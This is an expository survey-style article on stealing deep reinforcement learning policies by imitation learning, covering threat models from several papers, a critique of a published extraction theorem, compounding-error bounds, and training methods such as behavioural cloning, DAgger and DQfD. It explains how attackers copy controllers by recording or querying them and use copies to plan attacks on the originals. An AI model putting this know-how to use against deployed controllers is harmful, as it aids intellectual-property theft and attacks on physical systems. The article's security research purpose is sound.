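# Model extraction of deep reinforcement learning policies by imitation learning

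## Policies, rewards and what it means to copy one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions. Engineers have applied the method to video games, robots, self-driving cars and commercial cooling systems. Anyone who can observe such a network can record the actions it takes in each situation, then train a second network on that record until the two behave much alike. Security researchers call this model extraction, or model stealing. For reinforcement learning, the training techniques come mostly from imitation learning, which studies how to learn a skill from recordings of an expert. Few experiments have been published, and the four central ones all run in simulation.

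### The task, the policy and the return

Researchers describe a task of this kind as a Markov decision process. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) defines it with five parts: the possible states of the environment, the actions available to the agent (the program that acts), the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, the reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much distant rewards count relative to immediate ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

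CartPole is the standard small example. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the agent has to keep it upright by pushing the cart. In the rules given on the *Cart Pole* documentation page of Gymnasium, a library of test tasks, a state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent can push left or right with a fixed force, and it earns one point per step. An episode, meaning one run from start to finish, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or when it reaches the step limit, which is 200 in the older version of the task and 500 in the newer. Chen and colleagues use 200 steps, so a perfect score in their experiments is 200 points. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, use episodes of 500 steps.

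A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Its general form is π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes it. In CartPole, the network takes in four numbers and chooses between left and right. The return is the total reward over one episode. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, write it as the sum of γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) over the steps t, so later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, the value Behzadan and Hsu use for their copies, a point earned 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point. The discount matters during training, but researchers usually compare a finished copy with its target, the policy it imitates, by the undiscounted return, which in CartPole is the number of steps the pole stayed up.

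### How targets learn, and why some of them act at random

Value-based methods learn how good each action is. The quantity they estimate is Q(s, a), the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and E is the average over chance. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow it. DQN, short for deep Q-network, trains a network with one output per action until the two sides of the equation roughly agree. To act, the program computes every output and takes the action with the highest. If the outputs are 61 for left and 64 for right, the cart goes right, and it will do so every time that state recurs, so a trained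 DQN policy is deterministic. Because DQN needs an output for each action, it only works for tasks with a finite list of actions, as Chen and colleagues note. It couldn't score every possible steering angle, for example.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, runs whole episodes and makes the actions from high-return episodes more probable, including any bad actions in those episodes. Actor-critic methods reduce this problem by training two components. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic estimates the return to expect from each state. The method then adjusts each action's probability according to its advantage, which is the return that followed the action minus the critic's estimate. If the critic estimates 60 points from a state and the agent collects 70 after pushing left, the advantage is 10 and pushing left becomes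 more probable in that state.

Most targets in the extraction literature are actor-critic policies. A2C (advantage actor-critic) is the basic version. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how far one update can move the policy, ACKTR sets a similar limit by a different calculation, and ACER reuses stored experience. Chen and colleagues treat each of these, along with DQN, as a separate algorithm family, and they begin their attack by guessing which family the target belongs to.

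A PPO network outputs action probabilities, and the program samples an action from them. Training depends on this sampling, because the agent can only learn the advantage of pushing left if it sometimes pushes left. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the program keeps sampling after training, so a network that gives "right" a probability of 0.8 still pushes left one time in five. Actor-critic training doesn't require this, though. *Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) uses soft actor-critic (SAC) for its simulated walking robots. The SAC network outputs a bell curve over continuous actions. The program samples from the curve during training but uses only the mean afterwards, so the deployed policy is as deterministic as a DQN.

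Anyone copying a deterministic target needs to see its action in a given state only once, because it will always take the same action there. When the target samples its actions, one observation gives only a single draw from its action distribution. In CartPole, a second draw from exactly the same state is hardly ever available, because the state consists of four continuous numbers.

### Why owners value policies

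Training a reliable policy takes expertise, precise simulation and real-world testing, according to Zhuang and colleagues. Sajid, Shen and Shoukry add in a December 2023 conference paper, *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, that the algorithm behind an industrial controller is often known, and that the intellectual property is in the parameters, which have been tuned and validated at length. Someone with a good estimate of a controller can also predict its next actions and plan an attack around them.

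How much owners should worry about copying depends on the policy. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) argues for calm because firms train driving policies on vast and varied proprietary data, an attacker with a handful of robots may be unable to collect enough behaviour to copy one, and an imperfect copy often performs worse. The argument is reasonable for large policies, but it comes from a paper that concedes that copying may remove its own watermark. It also has little bearing on the small controllers that extraction experiments have tested.

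### Accuracy, fidelity and the weights

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey from March 2026, defines model extraction as cloning a deployed model by querying it repeatedly and observing its outputs, without access to its parameters or training data. Work on policies uses the term a little more broadly, because some attackers only watch the policy and never choose its inputs.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of what a copy should achieve. It deals with classifiers, networks that assign labels to inputs. Accuracy extraction maximises the probability that the copy's label matches the true one. Fidelity extraction maximises the probability that the copy's label matches the target's, even when the target is wrong, over some chosen distribution of inputs. The two goals coincide if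 the target makes no mistakes, but targets usually do. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) gives the example of a target that misclassifies four points. A copy that repeats all four mistakes has higher fidelity but lower accuracy than one that corrects them. A thief who wants to stop paying for the service would prefer the corrected copy, while an attacker who wants to practise further attacks on the copy would prefer the one with the mistakes.

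An environment such as CartPole doesn't label "push left" or any other action as correct in a given state, so a policy is judged by its return instead of an accuracy score. Chen and colleagues set a threshold for each goal. Their attack succeeds if the copy's expected return differs from the target's by at most δ and the expected distance between the two policies' actions on the same states is at most ξ. They measure this distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. Because the condition on return uses the absolute difference, a copy that outscores its target by more than δ would fail if the condition is read strictly, although the same paper describes accuracy extraction as matching or exceeding the target.

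Fidelity also depends on which states one checks. Sajid and colleagues set the most demanding test, which requires the largest gap between the copy's action and the target's, over all possible states, to stay below a threshold the attacker picks. A copy could fail this test even if it agrees with its target in every state the target normally visits. Disagreement in other states matters because small errors can carry a copy into states it was not trained on, where its errors grow (compounding error).

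None of these goals requires recovering the target's weights, the numbers inside the network, and inputs and outputs do not determine them. The most common kind of unit passes on its input when the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Doubling such a unit's bias and every weight leading into it, then halving the weights leading out, leaves the network's function unchanged. So does reordering the units in a layer or adding one that never fires. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that an outside observer can at best identify the class of networks that behave identically. They also prove that checking whether two networks belong to the same class is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of weights are known.

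Knowing the owner's training procedure is not enough to reproduce a model exactly. Jagielski and Papernot recount that when the same team ran a defender's learning algorithm twice, the resulting models differed because of random starting weights, the order of the training data and even nondeterminism in the graphics processor. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) reports that an adversary with all the training data and hyperparameters reached a fidelity of 93.4% at most.

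Sajid and colleagues come closest to an exception, because their algorithm searches the space of weights and guarantees, under its assumptions, that one of its candidates lies near the true weights. But their attacker knows the network's architecture, and the network that balances a pendulum in their first experiment has 11 parameters, by the paper's notation. Their final test also concerns actions rather than weights.

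### The return ratio

The usual measure of success is the return ratio, which is the copy's average return divided by the target's. A CartPole copy that averages 190 points against a target's 200 has a ratio of 0.95. Zhuang and colleagues average over eight episodes, each with a random starting state.

The ratio needs a sensible zero, which many tasks lack. In CartPole even a useless policy earns a point for each step before the pole falls, so a low ratio can mean that the copy has learned nothing at all. Negative rewards cause worse trouble. Zhan and colleagues trained a pair of policies to find the corner of a grid, at a cost of one point per step and with a limit of 100 steps, while making the pair hard to copy. The pair averaged −15.27 and the copy −45.18. Simple division gives a ratio of about 3, as if the copy were three times better, when it took three times as long. Zhuang and colleagues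 avoid this in their robot-arm tasks, where returns run from −50 to 0, by subtracting the floor first:

return ratio = (copy's return + 50) / (target's return + 50)

The same correction on the grid, with a floor of −100, gives 0.65. Ratios with and without a floor are on different scales, so comparing results across tasks requires knowing which kind was used.

### What each attacker has to work with

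Results also depend on how much help the attacker gets, and the four main papers assume very different amounts.

| Attack | What the attacker sees of the target | Environment | Reward | Knowledge of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Hsu | Recorded states and actions, 1,000 to 5,000 observations | A replica, such as a simulator | The exact reward at every step | None |
| Chen and colleagues | States and chosen actions while the target runs; no confidence scores | The target's normal environment | Absent from the stated assumptions, but the method needs it | None |
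| Sajid and colleagues | Passive observations, 150 per run | Imperfect knowledge of the dynamics | A noisy version of the training objective | Architecture and a bounded range for the weights |
| Zhuang and colleagues | An action for any state the attacker submits, up to a query budget | None | None | None assumed, though the copies reuse the target's architecture |

Chen and colleagues' threat model mentions only states and actions, but their algorithm also needs rewards to calculate returns. It takes the environment as an input and trains the attacker's own policies, discarding those whose return is too low until 50 remain for each algorithm family and task. It then repeats the imitation until the copy's return reaches the target's.

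The noisy objective in Sajid and colleagues is also a generous assumption. It lets the attacker estimate the discounted return that any set of weights would earn, with an error below a known bound. An attacker with that ability, or with a simulator and a reward signal, could train a competent policy with no target to copy. The observations add information about how this particular target behaves.

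Zhuang and colleagues give their attacker almost no information about the target. The attacker does not know what the inputs mean or what range they fall in, so a state vector it sends may describe something physically impossible. But it can submit any input it likes, and the experiments allow up to 50 million queries. An attacker who can only watch a robot cannot submit queries at all. The table therefore does not rank the attacks from weak to strong, and a higher return ratio in one paper than in another is little evidence that its method is better.

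### Who was first

Model extraction began with supervised models, and the papers on policies trace it to 2016 work by Tramèr and colleagues on stealing models through prediction services. Behzadan and Hsu posted an extraction attack on deep reinforcement learning in June 2019. They used imitation learning to copy DQN, A2C and PPO policies in CartPole, then used the copies to build attacks on the originals. Zhan and colleagues presented work on protection against cloning at a workshop in late 2019, and Piazza and Behzadan (2021) tested the defence sketched in the 2019 extraction paper in *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)*. Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a conference in 2021, mistakenly call their attack the first against deep reinforcement learning; they cite Behzadan and Hsu's paper on watermarking but not the one on extraction.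 They did add a step that identifies the algorithm family and a direct measurement of how closely the copy's actions match the target's.

Sajid and colleagues also claimed novelty in 2023, writing that they "introduce" the problem for cyber-physical systems (physical systems controlled by computers), but they cite none of the earlier work on policies. Zhuang and colleagues cite the papers by Behzadan and Hsu and by Chen and colleagues, and claim to be first only in stealing a policy without its environment. Such oversights are surprising in so small a field. It has stayed small, and in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues still describe research on the security of reinforcement learning as comparatively limited.

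## The claim that extraction is imitation learning

Chen and colleagues build their attack on the claim that extracting a policy is equivalent to imitation learning. If they are right, an attacker can use the algorithms and guarantees of imitation learning unchanged. The claim also implies that a copy which acts almost like its target will earn almost the same return. They offer Theorem 3.1 as proof, but it has a serious gap because it leaves out what happens after a wrong action.

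### The definition and the theorem

Take the states s₁ to s_T of one episode with T steps. Let aᵢ be the target's action in state sᵢ and bᵢ the copy's action in the same state. Chen and colleagues call an attack a (δ, ξ) extraction attack if two inequalities hold for every such sequence of states:

| E[ Σ r(sᵢ, aᵢ) ] − E[ Σ r(sᵢ, bᵢ) ] | ≤ δ

E[ d( {a₁, …, a_T}, {b₁, …, b_T} ) ] ≤ ξ

The first inequality is the accuracy requirement. The second, in which d is the distance between the two action distributions, is the fidelity requirement.

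They then define an ε-imitation learning algorithm as one that produces a policy satisfying the second inequality, with ε in place of ξ. This makes the fidelity half of the theorem true almost by definition, so the substantive claim is the one about the return.

The theorem concerns an attacker who has such an algorithm and uses it to train a copy. Let t be the expected number of actions on which the copy and the target differ. The attacker can then carry out a (δ, ξ) extraction attack if:

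- the attacker's hypothesis class, meaning the set of policies a learner can represent, is the same as the class in which an imitation learner would search for the target policy;
- the largest reward the copy can collect on t actions is smaller than δ;
- ξ ≤ ε.

In the proof, the attacker picks sequences of states at random, feeds them to the target and records its actions. The attacker then trains a copy on this data and repeats the process until the copy is good enough. Fidelity follows from the guarantee on the imitation algorithm. For the return, Chen and colleagues reason that the rewards cancel wherever the two policies agree, which leaves only the t steps where they differ. The reward from those steps can't exceed the total reward of the t highest-reward state-action pairs in the task. By assumption that total is below δ, so the two returns differ by less than δ.

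The condition on the thresholds is reversed and should read ε ≤ ξ. With ε = 0.05 and ξ = 0.01, the paper's condition holds, but a copy at a distance of 0.04 meets the imitation guarantee and fails the extraction requirement. The error does not affect the experiments, because Chen and colleagues set the two thresholds equal.

The argument about returns also requires that rewards are never negative. On the grid where Zhan and colleagues gave a reward of −1 per step, the largest reward on t actions is −t. That is below any δ, so even a bad copy would meet the condition. Even with positive rewards, the algebra counts only what the copy earns on the steps where it differs from the target. If the target earns 1 on such a step and the copy earns 0, the gap is 1 but the formula gives 0. Chen and colleagues wrote this part of the derivation as an inequality in their preprint and as an equality in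 the conference version. Both are false, and the equality is the stronger claim. The final bound still holds, at least for non-negative rewards, because the highest-reward pairs are worth at least as much as anything the target earned.

The proof also does not match the attack. In the threat model, the attacker runs the target in its normal environment without manipulating the states, whereas in the proof the attacker chooses them. The algorithm that Chen and colleagues test follows the threat model.

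A harder problem is that the number t has no fixed relation to the distance d when policies sample their actions. Suppose the target pushes right with probability 0.8 in every state and the copy has the same probabilities, so that d is zero. Two independent draws still differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so over 200 steps a perfect copy disagrees with its target on 64 actions on average. The theorem would then guarantee the copy's return only to within 64 points.

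### One fixed sequence of states

The main gap is in the definition, which compares the two policies on the same states s₁ to s_T, taken from the target's run. When the copy runs on its own, its actions help determine the next state, so one wrong action can change every state after it.

In CartPole, the first inequality can't distinguish a good policy from a bad one. The agent earns one point per step whichever way it pushes, so any policy collects 200 points on a fixed sequence of 200 states. The gap in return is therefore zero even for a policy that always pushes left, which would soon drop the pole in the real task.

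The error can be large. Suppose a copy has a 1% chance of choosing a wrong action at each step of a 200-step episode. It makes 2 wrong actions on average, and under the theorem each loses at most one point, so the copy should lose about 2 points and earn 198. But if any wrong action ends the episode, the copy earns the point for step k only if its first k actions were all correct, which has probability 0.99ᵏ. Only 13% of episodes reach the end, and adding the probabilities from k = 1 to k = 200 gives an expected return of about 86. The copy therefore loses about 114 points, not the 2 calculated from the theorem.

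This example is a worst case. In CartPole itself, the next few pushes can usually correct a single bad one. But Theorem 3.1 has no term for how much harm a mistake does later on, so its result is the same whether or not later actions can correct the mistake.

The definition requires closeness on *every* sequence of states, including those a copy reaches after a mistake, but this doesn't ensure a similar return if the copy samples its actions. The copy in the example errs 1% of the time in every state, so it is close to its target everywhere, yet it loses more than half the return. For two deterministic policies, the requirement makes the theorem empty. If they differ in even one state, a sequence that repeats this state T times puts them as far apart as the distance allows. Any useful guarantee would therefore force them to agree in all states, and an attacker with such an algorithm would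 already have a perfect copy.

Chen and colleagues nearly concede this point. They write that a copy may have the same behaviour as the target but earn less reward, which they attribute to the randomness of imitation learning. They repeat the training until the returns match, which is a sensible remedy, but the assurance about return then comes from measuring it rather than from imitation.

### How mistakes compound

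Researchers in imitation learning had analysed this problem a decade earlier. The standard result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, and it covers behavioural cloning, which trains a copy by supervised learning on recorded states and actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it in terms of costs. In terms of return it reads:

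copy's return ≥ target's return − T²ε

Here ε is the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the target, averaged over the states that the *target* visits. The bound requires only that the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1, so it holds for any reward on that scale, including one the attacker never sees.

The square comes from two factors of T. The copy has T opportunities to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. After that mistake, it may be in a state absent from its training data. The bound assumes nothing about its behaviour there, so it can lose all the remaining points, of which there are at most T.

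For the copy above, T²ε is 40,000 × 0.01 = 400 points. Only 200 are available, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 2 points, ε would have to be 0.00005, or one wrong action in 20,000.

The growth in loss with episode length is easiest to see at low error rates. CartPole has had episodes of 200 and 500 steps. If any mistake again ends the episode, and the copy makes one in 10,000 steps, it loses about 2 points in the shorter episode and about 12 in the longer one, or six times as many.

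The bound is also tight, meaning that on some tasks the loss does grow this way. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its own last prediction as input. By the formula they give, a program with a 1% error rate in training makes about 76 mistakes over 200 steps, rather than the 2 expected if the error rate stayed at 1%.

The same paper has a tighter bound for the many tasks in which mistakes do less damage. Let u be the most points that a single wrong action can lose if the target takes over immediately afterwards. The total loss is then at most uTε, provided that ε measures disagreement in the states the *copy* visits. With u = 1, the copy with a 1% error rate loses at most 2 points, the same figure as in Theorem 3.1. So Chen and colleagues' accounting is correct for tasks in which a wrong action loses no more than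 the reward for its own step. With u = 10 the loss can reach 20 points, and with u = 200 the bound is T²ε again.

Recordings of the target show only the states that the target visits. To measure ε, the rate at which the copy errs, in the states that the copy visits, the attacker must run the copy and query the target for the action it would take in each state. DAgger, the training method that Ross and colleagues propose, is based on this idea.

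### When episode length stops mattering

For many years researchers took the T² bound as a reason to distrust behavioural cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that part of the problem lay in the analysis. Let n be the number of recorded episodes, |Π| the number of policies in the copy's hypothesis class, and R the largest possible total reward in an episode. For a deterministic target, with probability at least 1 − p:

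target's return − copy's return ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / p) / n

The newer analysis has R where the older one has RT, up to a constant, so the number of steps, T, no longer appears. In a task that gives up to one point per step, R equals T, so the loss in points grows in proportion to T instead of T², and the loss as a share of the maximum return does not grow with T.

Foster and colleagues get this result by treating each episode as a unit. Let ρ be the probability that the copy and the target differ *at least once* in an episode. The copy loses at most R if they differ and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is at most R · ρ. The attacker can measure ρ with either policy in control, because both visit the same states until their first disagreement, and this removes the problem of measuring errors in the wrong states.

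In the worked example ρ is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.87, so the loss is at most 173 points. The true loss is 114. The same idea repairs Theorem 3.1 for deterministic targets if R · ρ ≤ δ replaces the condition about reward on t actions. Under this condition, to keep the loss in 200-step CartPole to at most 2 points, the copy can depart from its target in at most one episode in 100.

The bound holds only if the attacker trains the copy to minimise the log loss, the sum of log(1 / π(a | s)) over the recorded pairs, which heavily penalises the copy for giving a low probability to an action the target took. The copy must also use the same network at every step, as almost all deep reinforcement learning does. With a separate network for each step, |Π| grows with T and the old dependence on T returns. Finally, the hypothesis class has to contain the target.

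Most of the targets in Chen and colleagues' experiments are not deterministic, and Foster and colleagues prove that a target is harder to copy when it samples its actions. The loss then shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it can take four times as many episodes instead of twice as many. In the worst case, the number of episodes needed grows with T², and no imitation algorithm can avoid this, even one that queries the target while it learns. This worst case arises only when the target's random choices have a large effect on its return. A CartPole policy that pushes the wrong way one time in five but always recovers is much easier to copy, because each random choice changes its expected return very little.

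Limited experiments agree with the theory. Foster and colleagues cloned experts in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and in the Atari game BeamRider, and varied the episode length. With rewards scaled to keep the expert's average return at 1 or below, longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss in Walker2d and slightly reduced it in BeamRider. They chose both tasks because longer episodes are no harder per step, which is not true of every task an attacker might care about.

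### Continuous actions

Counting wrong actions makes sense when there are only two possible actions, but a steering angle or the force on a robot's joint is a continuous number, and a copy will practically never output exactly the same number as its target. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves a version of this. A learner that sees n exact samples of a well-behaved function can reduce its typical error to about 1/n, but in the worst case the expected share of inputs on which its output is not exactly right stays at 100%. In Theorem 3.1, t would then equal T, and the attacker would have to accept a δ larger than the whole return.

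The natural alternative is to measure the distance between the copy's action and the target's. Simchowitz and colleagues show that even when these distances are small, the resulting errors can grow exponentially. They construct tasks with a smooth, deterministic target and a stable physical system, in which disturbances die away quickly both when the system is left alone and when the target controls it. With enough data, a learner can make its average error on the target's states arbitrarily small. But for any algorithm that produces smooth, deterministic copies, there is at least one of these tasks on which the copy's error in use over T steps grows in proportion to 1.05ᵀ times the training error, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the copy is. Over 200 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 17,000.

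The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart from the recordings. Each system has its own target policy, which would destabilise the other system. A copy that imitates well therefore risks stabilising the wrong system. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not be an imitation. In a simulation of one such task, applying no control worked better in the long run than every learned policy. Ordinary behavioural cloning suffered badly from compounding errors. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise, did better, and committing to blocks of four or eight actions improved them further.

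How much of this applies to extraction depends on the attacker's access. The theorem covers an attacker who has recordings, does not know the system's dynamics and cannot interact with the environment or the target, such as someone with only a robot's logs. It does not cover the attacker in Chen and colleagues, who can practise in the environment, or the one in Zhuang and colleagues, who can query the target on any state. Even plain behavioural cloning avoids the problem if the recordings cover a wide enough range of states. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself may be unstable, no method working from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

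Walker2d also has continuous actions, but Foster and colleagues' copies showed no such growth there, so continuous actions allow exponential error without making it typical.

### A hypothesis class is not a training algorithm

The remaining condition in Theorem 3.1 is that the two hypothesis classes be the same. The proof never uses this condition, but Chen and colleagues later rely on it to justify the first stage of their attack. They restate it as a requirement that the attacker use the target's training algorithm, and conclude that the attacker must first identify that algorithm.

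The restatement is a mistake because a policy's hypothesis class depends on the network's architecture and on the rule that turns its outputs into actions. The training algorithm searches that class, and two different algorithms can search the same one.

In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, the default networks for A2C, PPO, ACER and ACKTR all have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and only the DQN network differs, with one hidden layer. As described, four of the five families share a hypothesis class, so an attacker would satisfy the condition without knowing which of the four trained the target. Chen and colleagues also changed the hypothesis class while keeping the algorithm the same, when they added a hidden layer to each family's networks to test their classifier on unfamiliar targets.

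Even DQN and PPO networks can encode the same choices. The DQN in the earlier example outputs 61 for left and 64 for right. A PPO network turns its outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between them. With the same two outputs, it pushes right with probability 0.95. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten widens the difference from 3 to 30, and the probability of pushing left falls below one in a trillion. The PPO network then follows the DQN's policy except in states where the two values are nearly tied.

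In the other direction, a DQN can copy a stochastic policy with only limited fidelity, because a DQN policy is deterministic and cannot push right 80% of the time in a given state. But this limit comes from the rule for choosing actions, and a programmer could make the same network sample from its outputs instead. The limit also doesn't prevent accuracy extraction. If the other 20% of pushes were mistakes, a copy that always pushed right in those states would earn more reward than its target.

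An attacker also needs less than equality. Foster and colleagues assume only that the copy's class *contains* the target. The only drawback of a larger class is that |Π| is bigger, so the copy may need more data. To meet the assumption in Walker2d, they gave the copy the same architecture as the expert, two layers of 64 units, with random starting weights. The expert had been trained with PPO for 500,000 steps. They trained the copy only by supervised learning, and the theory's prediction about episode length held. Their guarantee doesn't depend on how the target learned its policy.

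If the class does not contain the target, even rare disagreements between the copy and the target can be serious. Suppose the best policy available to the copy still disagrees with the target on 0.1% of steps. This adds a loss of the order of R · T · 0.001 to Foster and colleagues' bound for ordinary behavioural cloning. In 200-step CartPole that is 40 points, and more recordings will not remove it. The mismatch can come from the network's size, but also from differences in what the learner and the expert can perceive or do, such as those between a robot and a human (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*). For example, an attacker who sees still images of a cart lacks the velocities that the target receives as inputs. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that a learner in this position is bound to make some mistakes, so it must interact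 with the environment.

An attacker therefore has good reason to ask what the target observes and how large a network it might need. The training algorithm could still matter if some algorithms are better at finding a good copy. Experiments would have to test this, since Theorem 3.1 does not address it.

### What the reduction establishes

Chen and colleagues call extraction and imitation learning equivalent, but they prove only that imitation implies extraction. The converse also holds when extraction is defined by fidelity, because the two definitions then impose the same requirement. But it fails when extraction is defined by return alone, because a policy trained from scratch on the task's rewards can match the target's return without imitating the target.

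The reduction shows that imitation algorithms are suitable tools for extraction, and an attacker who uses them faces difficulties that imitation researchers already know. A copied policy that agrees closely with the target has high fidelity by definition. It earns a similar return only if its mistakes barely reduce the return or if it completes whole episodes without making any. The reduction doesn't establish whether a particular algorithm will reach that level of agreement with a particular target.

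For deterministic policies with discrete actions, an attacker can check this without a reward signal or an environment. ρ is the same whichever policy is in control, so the attacker can hold out some recorded episodes of the target and count how many contain an action the copy would not have taken. If none of 100 held-out CartPole episodes contains such an action, ρ is below 3% with 95% confidence, and the copy's expected return is within 6 points of the target's.

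## How the copy is trained

An attacker who has recorded a target's states and actions can train a copy on them in several ways. The choice depends on whether the attacker also has access to the target itself, an environment in which to run the copy, or the task's rewards.

| Method | Recordings of the target | Live answers from the target | Copy acts in the environment | Task rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
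| Behavioural cloning | Yes | No | No | No |
| DAgger | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DQfD | Yes, with rewards | No | Yes, after pretraining | Yes |
| GAIL | Yes | No | Yes | No |

### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning treats each recorded state as an input and the target's action in that state as the correct output. Training starts from a network with random weights and adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the target's actions. The attacker can run the resulting policy immediately.

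For discrete actions, the copy is trained to minimise the log loss. If the target pushed right, the pair adds 0.11 to the loss when the copy gave that push a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when it gave a probability of 0.1. The log loss also works for targets that sample their actions. If a target pushes right 80% of the time across a group of similar states, the copy's average loss there is lowest when it gives "right" a probability of 0.8. With enough recordings, cloning can therefore recover the target's probabilities even though the attacker sees only its actions.

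For continuous actions, Zhuang and colleagues use the Huber loss. If e is the difference between the copy's action and the target's, the loss is:

½e² if |e| < 1, and |e| − ½ otherwise

Squaring makes the loss smooth near a perfect match, and the second formula stops a few very large errors from dominating the training. The second formula makes little difference in the paper's experiments, where the target's actions lie between −1 and 1. If the copy's actions also stay in that range, no error can exceed 2, and an error of 1.5 gives a loss of 1.0 instead of the 1.125 given by the first formula.

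The Huber loss suits the paper's targets, which always give the same action in the same state. It would be a poor choice for a target that randomly swerves left or right around an obstacle, because a copy that outputs a single number would minimise its loss by steering between the two, straight at the obstacle.

Cloning from few recordings often fails because errors compound. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) tested cloning on nine control tasks, using recorded trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each. In CartPole, copies cloned from one trajectory kept the pole up for an average of 72 of 200 steps, compared with 19 for a random policy. With ten trajectories, the average rose to 177. More data did not always help. In the simulated two-legged Walker, where the target scored 6,717, cloning scored 5,947 from 11 trajectories but only 1,599 from 25. Ho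 and Ermon averaged over several training runs only on their smaller tasks, so one unlucky run could explain the drop in Walker.

An attacker can often record far more than this. Ten of these trajectories contain about 500 pairs, as many as two and a half full CartPole episodes, and the smallest set of recordings in Behzadan and Hsu is twice as large. Plain cloning might therefore have worked well on their targets. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues report trying it, so their experiments can't show whether the more complex methods were necessary.

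### DAgger: asking the target about the copy's own mistakes

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the data that cloning lacks. The attacker first clones the target from recordings, then runs the copy in the environment and records the states it reaches. The target supplies the action it would take in each state. The attacker adds these state-action pairs to the training data and retrains the copy on all of it. The attacker repeats this with each new copy and keeps the one that does best on held-out data.

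A cloned CartPole policy might let the pole lean 8 degrees, further than it ever leans under the target policy, so the recordings of the target contain no example of what to do in that state. With DAgger, the attacker submits the state to the target, which returns "push right", and then adds the state and action to the training data for the next copy.

The first copies may be so poor that they mostly reach states a better copy would never visit. Ross and colleagues therefore let the target control some of the steps during data collection. They found that the simplest schedule often works best: the target controls the first round, and the copy controls all later rounds.

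Their guarantee builds on the uTε bound. Here u is the loss in performance from a single wrong action, and ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the combined set of states that the copies visited. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one copy in the series meets the bound up to a constant. The guarantee is useful when the target can recover quickly from the copy's mistakes, but the target's answer doesn't help if the pole can no longer be kept from falling.

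Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a person as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on both games. The Mario experiment is closer to model extraction because a program can answer as many queries as the attacker sends.

To use DAgger, an attacker needs live query access and somewhere to run the copy. An attacker has query access if they can send states to a policy on a server, or if they own a robot and can feed its controller invented sensor readings. None of the four main papers tests DAgger. Only Behzadan and Hsu's attacker has both requirements, because it can alter what the target observes, but Behzadan and Hsu train their copies on passive recordings.

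Live access also makes it easier to copy a target that samples its actions, because the attacker can submit the same state repeatedly to estimate the probability of each action. If the target pushes right with a probability of 0.8, the share of right pushes in 100 submissions will be within about 0.08 of that figure 95% of the time.

DAgger's drawback is that it needs the expert throughout training, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes. An attacker who loses access to the target after the first round has only a policy trained by behavioral cloning.

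### DQfD: imitation mixed with reinforcement learning

Behzadan and Hsu train their copies with Deep Q-Learning from Demonstrations, or DQfD. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, designed it for systems that have logs from an earlier controller but no accurate simulator. Each entry in the recordings contains a state, the target's action, the reward and the next state. From these, the method trains a network that estimates the value Q of each action, as DQN does. It minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

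J = J_DQ + λ₁J_n + λ₂J_E + λ₃J_L2

The first, J_DQ, is the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation over one step. The current network picks the best next action and an older snapshot of the network estimates that action's value, which reduces overestimation. J_n is the same quantity over n steps, with n = 10 in Behzadan and Hsu. It adds up ten recorded rewards before using an estimate, so information about later rewards reaches earlier states faster. J_L2 penalises large weights to keep the network from overfitting a small set of recordings.

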